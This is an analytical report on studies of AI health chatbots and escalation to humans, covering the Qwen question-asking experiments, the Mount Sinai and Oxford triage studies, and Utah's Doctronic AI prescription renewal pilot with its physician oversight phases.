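When given three options instead of two, Qwen reached a right diagnosis or deferred in 14 of the 32 states it had previously got wrong. But it no longer reached a right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 it had previously got right. The loss of right diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0006$). The fall in wrong diagnoses, from 32 to 30, could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.86$).

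The total fell only from 32 errors to 30 because new errors replaced old ones. If 14 of the original errors disappeared, at most 18 remained, so at least 12 of the 30 errors under the second policy were new.

With complete evidence, the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2. This is not clearly a benefit, because in 25 of those 50 states Qwen asked for information that did not exist, which the experiment counted as making no diagnosis. In the other 150 states, where a question could reveal something, the published totals imply that wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. This increase could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that asking made Qwen safer.

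The costs from the earlier example (100 for a wrong diagnosis, 5 for a human and 0.5 for a question) lead to the same conclusion. If a human takes every case without a diagnosis and is always right, the 200 states cost a total of 3,515 with two options and 3,525 with three, including Qwen's 130 requests for information. The third option therefore made almost no difference to the total for this model.

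### Chosen questions and random ones

A separate comparison helps explain why. Any new fact might improve a diagnosis, so a better result after a question does not prove the model chose the question well. Yang and Wu therefore took the 105 states in which Qwen asked a question and at least one fact was still hidden, and ran the last step twice. They revealed the fact Qwen had requested in one run, and a fact drawn at random from the same patient's hidden facts in the other. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random draw produced the fact Qwen had requested.

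Qwen made 71 diagnoses after choosing which fact to receive, and 46 (64.8%) were right. It made 60 after receiving a random fact, and 40 (66.7%) were right. Choosing the fact therefore led to six more right diagnoses and five more wrong ones. Qwen's questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

Yang and Wu call even the increase in diagnoses inconclusive, because it is just statistically significant by one method and just short of significance by another. In the 81 pairs with different facts, they ranked a right diagnosis above a deferral and a deferral above a wrong diagnosis. By this ranking, the chosen fact led to a better result in 16 pairs, a worse one in 16 and an equal one in 49.

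The random facts were a strong baseline, because they came from the patient's own record and many were probably relevant. A random question from a medical textbook would usually have been much less useful. Yang and Wu drew only one random fact for each state and ran this comparison only for Qwen. But Qwen picked from a short list of questions that all had answers, an advantage that an advice tool would not have.

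For an advice tool, a question that raises the model's confidence more than its accuracy is worse than no question. Suppose the user with the sore leg answers that she went running last week. A strain now looks more likely, so the tool may stop asking questions and recommend rest, although the run is weak evidence about whether she also has a clot.

### What would count as a correct handover

DDXPlus gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action. When a wrong diagnosis by Qwen turned into a deferral, there was no way to tell whether a clinician was needed or one more question would have been enough. Yang and Wu acknowledge this and do not claim that any of the deferrals was correct.

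The psychiatrists' labels in Safe-Psych come closest to filling this gap, but they record whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, not whether the case needs a human. Once the vomiting patient has mentioned the skipped insulin, the stomach pain and the odd breathing, a model has enough evidence to strongly suspect ketoacidosis. It should still hand the case over immediately, because the patient needs treatment that a chatbot cannot give. When a mild ache has several harmless explanations, the evidence may never support a single diagnosis, yet the user may not need a human.

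Researchers could instead show each stage of a case to several professionals and ask what the tool should do next. The professionals would need details of the service, such as how soon a human is available, because the right action in the same case can differ between services. If a nurse can join the chat within two minutes, handing over an unclear case causes little delay. If the next appointment is in three weeks, asking another question is probably better.

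A benchmark could allow for this by recording how much harm each wrong action would do and scoring the models at several staff costs. An operator could then look up the results for costs like its own. The professionals would still disagree about some cases. The benchmark should publish those disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote, because a case that divides experienced clinicians may be worth handing to a human.

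## Consumer health chatbots in the Mount Sinai and Oxford studies

In February 2026, the journal *Nature Medicine* published two studies that came closer to ordinary use than the laboratory tests. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January, using invented patients who described their whole case in one message. Researchers at the University of Oxford had members of the public talk to chatbots about invented illnesses, but the chatbots used models from 2024. OpenAI has objected to both studies.

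### Sixty cases for ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They tested all 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether the message included someone else's opinion of the symptoms. They collected the resulting 960 responses within four days of ChatGPT Health's launch.

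Each response had to give one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians on the research team independently set the right level, using guidelines one of them had compiled, and they agreed closely. They accepted a single level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the rest, the *edge cases*. A suspected deep vein thrombosis was an edge case, so the case of the user with the sore leg might have been one too, even after she mentioned her calf, the journey and the pill.

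The table covers the 30 vignettes with a single right answer.

| Right level | Vignettes | Responses at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of its 128 responses to cases where the patient could have stayed at home (65%). Race and sex made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out an important one.

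The over-triage is less serious than the percentage suggests. None of the 83 over-triaged responses sent the patient to an emergency department, and most recommended a scheduled appointment. The published rates imply that 61 of the 83 came from the versions without test results. In one vignette, a 24-year-old has had a sore throat for three days. When his message included a negative test for strep (a bacterial infection) and a normal white-cell count, ChatGPT Health recommended home care all 16 times. Without those results, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours 13 times, and it sometimes mentioned the need to check for strep. The physicians' answer was home care in both versions, but it is reasonable to recommend a test when no result is given. Even with test results, though, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in about a third of its responses to home-care cases.

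### Two diagnoses behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool did not tell patients with ketoacidosis to go to hospital, but it told them to go in 27 of 32 responses.

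Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The overall rate of under-triage therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the count includes:

| Emergencies counted | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 (52%) |
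| Those two and the four textbook emergencies | 33 of 192 (17%) |
| Ketoacidosis and the four textbook emergencies | 5 of 160 (3%) |

None of these figures estimates the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss in real use, because real users would bring a different mix of cases. The results do show that the tool reliably recognised emergencies with a familiar pattern but did badly on an asthma attack that was dangerous because of how it was developing.

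### Describing the danger and advising a wait

The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that he could still speak in full sentences and that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. It advised him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses when his message included the test results, and in 15 of 16 when it did not.

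The tool identified ketoacidosis but sometimes treated it as early or mild. One explanation described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring. All five responses that under-triaged ketoacidosis came from the version with test results, so the extra information may have made the advice less safe. This pattern is weak because it comes from only one patient with ketoacidosis.

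In both cases the tool already had the decisive fact but gave it too little weight, so another probing question would probably not have helped. An exclusion rule might have helped by making the software show emergency advice whenever a patient reported no relief from repeated inhaler use, whatever triage level the model had chosen. The rule would send some people to hospital unnecessarily. But if delaying care for a dangerous attack is 50 times as bad as a wasted visit, the rule is worth having as long as more than one in 50 of these patients needs emergency care.

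### When a friend says it's nothing serious

Half of the messages included an opinion from someone else, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a statement (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues put the odds ratio at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. Their model gives a higher figure because it also accounts for recommendations shifting much more easily in some vignettes than in others.

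Their summary attributes the effect to family or friends playing symptoms down, but according to their methods, the statements could be false alarms as well as false reassurance. The summary also says that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40. Of the 32 shifts that followed a statement, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and in cases with a single right answer the statements had no significant effect.

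A friend's opinion can change the advice in a borderline case, but the study does not show that this influence causes the tool to miss emergencies. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. That choice still matters, because a patient with a possible blood clot in the leg could wait two days for a scan.

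A tool could check for this effect by removing the friend's opinion from the message, assessing the case again and comparing the two results. If the urgency changed, it could ask about something the user can observe, or escalate the case. Users whose result stayed the same would get no extra questions.

### Crisis alerts that depended on blood tests

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US service that connects callers with counsellors. The banner is the closest thing to escalation in this study, but the user still has to contact the service.

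One vignette describes a 27-year-old man who has had suicidal thoughts for weeks and has considered an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. Those results are no evidence that he is safe. Both versions advised him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians accepted, but without the banner he lost the quickest route to a human.

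Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven suicide scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for four of the vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning they appeared more reliably when the danger was lower. The evidence for this is thin, because the banner appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

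The evidence that the alerts are inconsistent is much stronger. The man's two messages used the same answer format, so the format cannot explain why the banner disappeared. OpenAI may have fixed the fault since January, but such inconsistency could affect many people. Medical Economics reports OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A simple rule would be to show the banner whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, whatever else the message contains.

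### OpenAI's objection and a rerun with other models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the Mount Sinai design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold that way. The prompt required the tool to answer with one of four letters, rely only on the message, and choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this format could not capture advice that depends on what happens next.

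To find out how much the format mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) gave one of the 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, compared with ChatGPT Health's earlier score of 80.0% on the same versions.

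They then rewrote the messages the way a patient would write them, without changing the facts, and varied how the models had to answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

| Message | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

Free answers raised the rate of under-triage on these vignettes. They should have lowered it if the format had made the models look worse than they are. But every free answer that counted as under-triage recommended care within 24–48 hours, and many included conditions. For example, the models typically advised the ketoacidosis patient without test results to check his glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The two language models that graded these answers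 had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often rated such advice one level below emergency care. A physician on the team reviewed two sampled answers to the emergency vignettes and considered both safe.

Conditional advice is sensible, but it leaves the last step to the user. Suppose patients carry out each step they are told to take 80% of the time. If told "go to hospital now", 80% would go. If told "check your ketones, and go if they are high", only 64% of those who have a ketone meter and need hospital care would go. If the tool asked for the reading instead, it could base its advice on the result and ask again if the user didn't answer. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, but only 37% included a direct question to the patient.

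The format does not always shift the results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed a similar pattern, while two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues originally concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since withdrawn that general claim because their experiments cannot distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

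The models had trouble with the asthma vignette in every format. When the patient gave no test results, the six models sent him to the emergency department in only 7 of 42 responses, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. Either the models share a weakness, or the three physicians at Mount Sinai set the urgency too high. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the patient clearly needed an emergency department. All four physicians were members of the competing research teams. Records of what happened to real patients with similar attacks would be better evidence than another opinion.

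The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the rerun does not show that the product is safe, because it tested six other models instead, and no patient replied to any of them.

### What people left out in the Oxford trial

In the Oxford trial, people replied to the chatbots. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios written by doctors and decided what was wrong and what to do, such as whether to see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

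Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well on both. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines identified the condition over 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users, a statistically meaningful difference.

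The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% attracted the most attention, but the choice of action matters more for escalation. A person with a bleed in the brain needs to call an ambulance, whether or not they can name the bleed. People using the models chose the right action about 12 percentage points less often than the models did alone. The models alone were wrong in nearly 44% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

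The researchers read the transcripts of 30 conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean, the lead author, told NPR (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). Participants had to judge which facts mattered, but they did not have to notice or remember them, because the facts were in the scenario they had just read. A probing question can spare them from having to judge what matters.

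Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to get immediate medical help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. The word "suddenly" probably mattered, because a severe headache that starts within seconds is a well-known warning sign of this kind of bleed. The second person's stiff neck was already a good reason to ask whether the headache had come on suddenly.

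Some failures came from the models, which sometimes gave misleading or wrong information and often mixed good and bad recommendations in a way that participants found hard to sort out. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis. Better questions would not fix either problem, but a shorter reply with one clear recommendation might.

The participants were not ill, which limits how far the results apply to patients. Someone with a real headache can say how it feels and how it began, and has a stronger reason to keep answering questions. But they may also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type. The trial cannot show which effect is larger.

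OpenAI objects that the Oxford trial used an older version of ChatGPT, and says it has since corrected some of the problems. That is a fair objection to the percentages, but the models already identified nearly every condition when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would add little on that measure. Newer models would have to be better at getting the facts from users, and the models Hua and colleagues tested in 2026 still usually gave self-care advice in their first reply unless told to ask questions first.

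People in the Oxford trial could have a conversation with the chatbot, so the objection to the Mount Sinai format does not apply there. They still did no better than the control group. Conversations can reveal facts that a single message leaves out, but with those models they did not do so often enough to help.

### Questions as people search for them

The Oxford participants had a page of facts to draw on, but many real questions contain almost none. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 222 questions that people commonly ask search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They entered each one into the public versions of four chatbots in late 2024, and physicians judged the first reply without knowing which chatbot had written it.

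The physicians found 21.6% of Claude's replies problematic, the lowest share, and 43.2% of Llama's, the highest. They considered between 5% and 13% of replies unsafe, meaning that following the advice could harm a patient. A reply could be problematic because it left out a critical question. In one example, someone asks about "period bleeding" and the chatbot assumes, without asking, that she still menstruates. Bleeding after menopause can be a sign of cancer, so her answer could change the advice completely.

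These rates are not comparable with the 52% from Mount Sinai. Draelos and colleagues included all sorts of everyday questions, and most people who ask how to get rid of a headache don't have a bleed in the brain. Only one physician judged each question, so the study can't show how often a second would have disagreed. People may also write more to a chatbot than they type into a search engine. The study still supports one of the Oxford findings with a different kind of evidence. A chatbot that immediately answers a question with few details has to assume the missing facts, and physicians often thought the resulting advice was not good enough.

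### Tests of newer models

Later models have done better on some complete cases. The two *Nature Medicine* studies used GPT-4o and a small version of GPT-5, both of which OpenAI has since replaced. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of three later models on questions about breathing problems, the area in which ChatGPT Health had struggled. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The results show that the choice of model matters, and that even the best of the three under-triaged about one high-risk case in 12. The cases differ from the Mount Sinai asthma vignettes, so the lower rates do not prove that the models have improved.

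High stated confidence remains a poor sign that advice is safe. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave chatbots psychiatric cases that contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers with an available rating. Escalating cases to a human when a chatbot reported lower confidence would have caught none of the 23.

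OpenAI said in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). This matters because many people who use a chatbot in place of a doctor will be using it for free. But a company's own tests are weaker evidence than independent ones, and comparing its models with each other does not show how well any of them would do with a patient who leaves something out.

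Fraile Navarro and colleagues want researchers to write each patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it gives a recommendation. This would show whether the models' conditional advice becomes safe once they have the missing reading, but not whether real people answer the questions correctly or act on the advice. Repeating the Oxford trial with a current product would show that, and it would address both of OpenAI's objections, because participants would have real conversations with a new model.

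## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

The chatbots in the Mount Sinai and Oxford studies could only give advice. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has been assessing whether patients in Utah should get another supply of a medicine they already take. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Physicians also see the cases that the AI escalates, so the results cover both renewals and escalations and allow an estimate of the AI's sensitivity. The TACTiC trial of the statin form could not provide such an estimate because nobody checked the people the form refused.

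State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah has a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme that lets state officials waive rules for companies testing AI. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state will not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals as long as the company follows an agreed procedure. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

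The agreement had a 12-month term and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's November newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still describes the service as available, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a man has taken apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a year. Since his last prescription, he has developed a stomach ulcer, which could bleed dangerously while he takes the drug. To renew the prescription through Doctronic, he verifies his identity with an outside company and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks that the name on it matches his and reads the drug and dose.

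It then looks up his prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the AI asks him what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new symptoms or other changes in his health. It also asks about allergies, recent laboratory tests, and any other medicines and supplements. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* adds that the software uses a commercial database to screen for allergies and drug interactions.

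If the AI finds the renewal appropriate, it can approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 medicines it can renew include drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Medical Economics reports that each renewal costs $4 and that patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

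If another doctor has changed the man's dose, the pharmacy record should show the change, so he does not have to remember it. The record may not show his ulcer, so the interview has to include questions that would reveal it.

The agreement lists three automatic triggers: complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", conflicting information, and signs of possible complications from the medicine. It does not define the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check them as they could a published exclusion rule. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point, which users of NHS 111 online cannot do. Pharmacists can send any of the AI's renewals to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who knows the man might notice that he has also been buying ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely.

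Some users reach neither the AI interview nor a physician. If the software cannot identify the patient or read the label, it displays a message that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. The software abstains in these cases without escalating them, and the user may be about to run out of medicine.

### How the physicians' checks shrink

Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. In the third phase, they review a sample of 5–10% each month. The table shows what this means for 1,000 renewals if 90 are doubtful, the rate in the first results.

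| Phase | Renewals reviewed | Doubtful renewals a physician sees | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 90 | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | 1,000 | 90 | Afterwards |
| Three | 50–100 | About 5–9 | Afterwards |

A later review can reveal a fault in the system or lead someone to call the patient, but by then the patient may have taken the pills.

Accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics report that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, not the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase.

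If 250 patients each renewed one drug, the 190 drugs on the list would average little more than one patient each. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals included no such case, and a 29% chance that even the first 1,250 included none. Counting each drug class separately would give the state much more evidence before the AI worked alone.

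The agreement also sets no minimum for the measures it lists, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it. By contrast, TACTiC had to meet a standard for concordance that the researchers had set in advance. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state promises "consistent safety" before each move to the next phase, but without a set threshold, it can decide what that means after seeing the results. The state has not rushed so far, and seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase.

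### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's data for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

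For 100 requests, these percentages give the following breakdown. It counts a physician's wish for more information as a missed escalation.

| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |
| Renewal recommended | 6.5 | 65.5 | 72 |
| Total | 25.8 | 74.2 | 100 |

The AI caught about 19 of the 26 cases that needed a human, a sensitivity of about 75%. Its specificity was 88% and its precision 69%. The trigger in the earlier worked example had slightly better sensitivity and specificity but a precision of only 30%, because one case in 20 needed a human there, compared with one in four here.

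In some of the missed escalations, the AI may have failed to ask a question rather than failed to hand over the case. If the physician wanted to know when the patient last had a blood test, the AI could have asked the patient. If the physician wanted the result and the patient did not have it, the case needed someone who could order the test or obtain the result.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. If only the remaining 3% count as misses, there are about two misses per 100 requests and the sensitivity rises to 90%. But this method can lower the number of misses but not raise it, because the second physician did not review the approved renewals. If a second physician would have objected to 3% of those too, and an objection from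 either physician counted as a miss, the sensitivity would be about 70%.

The second physicians overruled about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections, so physicians often disagreed about what information a renewal requires. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reasonable support for the AI's judgement on the facts it had, but physicians and the AI can agree and still be wrong about a patient if they all rely on the same incomplete interview.

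The main weakness of the data is that the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the facts that the AI had gathered. If the man on apixaban did not mention his ulcer, they would probably approve his renewal, and it would count as a correct decision. The 2021 study of the statin form had a similar problem, but its clinicians verified some of the facts themselves and did not know the form's result. Doctronic's physicians could see the AI's recommendation, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

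The sample was also small. If it had contained 250 requests, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would run from about 63% to 84%, without accounting for these problems.

### Is the AI too cautious?

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said the system had been overly cautious and often escalated uncontroversial decisions. His office welcomes this caution in a new system and is not rushing to change it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

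The figures give some reason to wait. By the earlier cost rule, having a physician review all 100 requests costs $100c$, where $c$ is the cost of one review. Letting the AI complete 72 of them costs $28c + 6.5L$, where $L$ is the average loss from a missed escalation. The AI is cheaper only if $L$ is less than about 11 times $c$, or about 33 times $c$ with the more lenient count of misses. Making the AI less cautious could also raise the total cost. A change that removed four unneeded escalations but added one miss would save five reviews, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss cost less than five reviews.

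The harm from the AI's mistakes may be small. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and its AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, physicians had to authorise every prescription, so the lack of incidents reflects their work as well as the AI's. Average risk also hides big differences between medicines, since wrongly renewing apixaban is much more serious than wrongly renewing an antihistamine.

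Escalation can harm patients too, if they run out of medicine while they wait. The company and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These figures are a good reason to make renewals quick, but they do not measure how many missed doses this system prevents. The state said in the same update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A free same-day video visit would also avoid most of the harm from an unneeded escalation.

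### 2,317 requests and fewer than 600 renewals

The 72% figure makes the service look more automated than it has been. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September, or at most 26%. Nonalgorithmic relays these counts from data that Doctronic gave the state and that KUER, a Utah radio station, published on 22 October.

Nonalgorithmic does not break down the remaining 1,700 or so requests. If the AI kept recommending renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, 600 renewals would imply about 830 assessed requests, including 230 escalations. Nearly 1,500 requests would then have ended before the AI made a recommendation, perhaps because users failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list, or gave up. Alternatively, the AI may have escalated far more cases than it did in the first five months. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include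 the numbers of renewals accepted and denied, but the agreement does not specifically require a count of people who leave before a decision.

The difference matters for judging the trigger. If most of the missing users wanted a drug the service does not cover, a clearer initial list of what it covers would help them, as it would have helped users of Direct File. If they left during the interview, the questions may have driven away people with complicated histories, and neither the 72% nor the estimated sensitivity of 75% would reflect those cases.

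The service has also received far fewer requests than the company expected. Its founders thought tens of thousands of patients could use the service in the first year, according to Fortune (2026).

The same data include 13 renewals in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns. There were fewer than 600 renewals, so if physicians reviewed all of them, the 13 make up a little over 2%, roughly in line with the 3% from the first five months. This is compatible with the company's public claim of no adverse events, because physicians could stop those renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

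The state has begun an independent review. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, are doing it. Their independence should reduce any bias in the company's favour, but reading the same interviews would not fix the main weakness. They would learn more by phoning a random sample of patients, or by comparing the interviews with medical records, to find out which facts the AI missed.

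### A pharmacy record or the full medical record

The central dispute about the pilot is whether the AI should have to see those medical records, a question the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) examined in a memorandum of 6 May. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. Records from the patient's own doctor may also show blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. They may show that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. A hospital discharge summary could reveal the ulcer of the man on apixaban even if he never mentioned it.

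The office argues against requiring access to these records because human prescribers often work without them. Doctors on telehealth services renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a busy clinic may approve requests from a queue without much individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. A strict requirement would also exclude people with no regular doctor, an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah, and they may need the service most.

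The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, but Doctronic's AI can do neither. It also renews drugs for chronic conditions, where changes in blood tests and other measurements over time matter most.

The memorandum sets out three options. Under the strictest, the AI could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under the middle option, which the office chose, Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps, but patients could refuse both and still get a renewal. The system would record their reasons for refusing. The third option would leave the pilot unchanged.

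One of the memorandum's main reasons does not hold up well. It argues that the list of medicines already excludes those for which a full record would matter most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list attached to the agreement includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum cites kidney tests for patients on metformin and thyroid tests as examples of what a full record would add. It also recommends that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing apixaban, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

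Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, object that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They note that the public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. A better interview would recover some of this information, but a patient cannot report that his kidneys are getting worse if nobody has told him.

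The middle option could provide evidence to settle the dispute. For patients who share their records, the company could run the AI's assessment with and without the record, and have physicians judge the cases where the decision changed. If the record changed one decision in 500 for antihistamines but one in 20 for blood thinners, the state could require records only for blood thinners. The results might not apply to patients who refuse, since some of them may have something in their records they want to keep private.

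### Separate rules for riskier drugs

The memorandum already proposes stricter rules for some drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban or two similar medicines, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, black stools and other signs of bleeding. It would also ask about signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician.

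These questions suit the man with the ulcer, because he may notice black stools without knowing that they can mean bleeding in the stomach. They would miss an ulcer that had not bled yet. He might also say "no" once he has learned that a "yes" leads to a doctor's appointment he wants to avoid.

The proposed schedule of visits would help in both situations. Patients on these drugs would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician after about 90 days, and then have a physician's review twice a year. Patients who take the steroid prednisone long-term would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months. A fixed schedule does not depend on what the patient types or how confident the AI is. It sends some people to a physician unnecessarily, but it limits how long a problem can go unnoticed.

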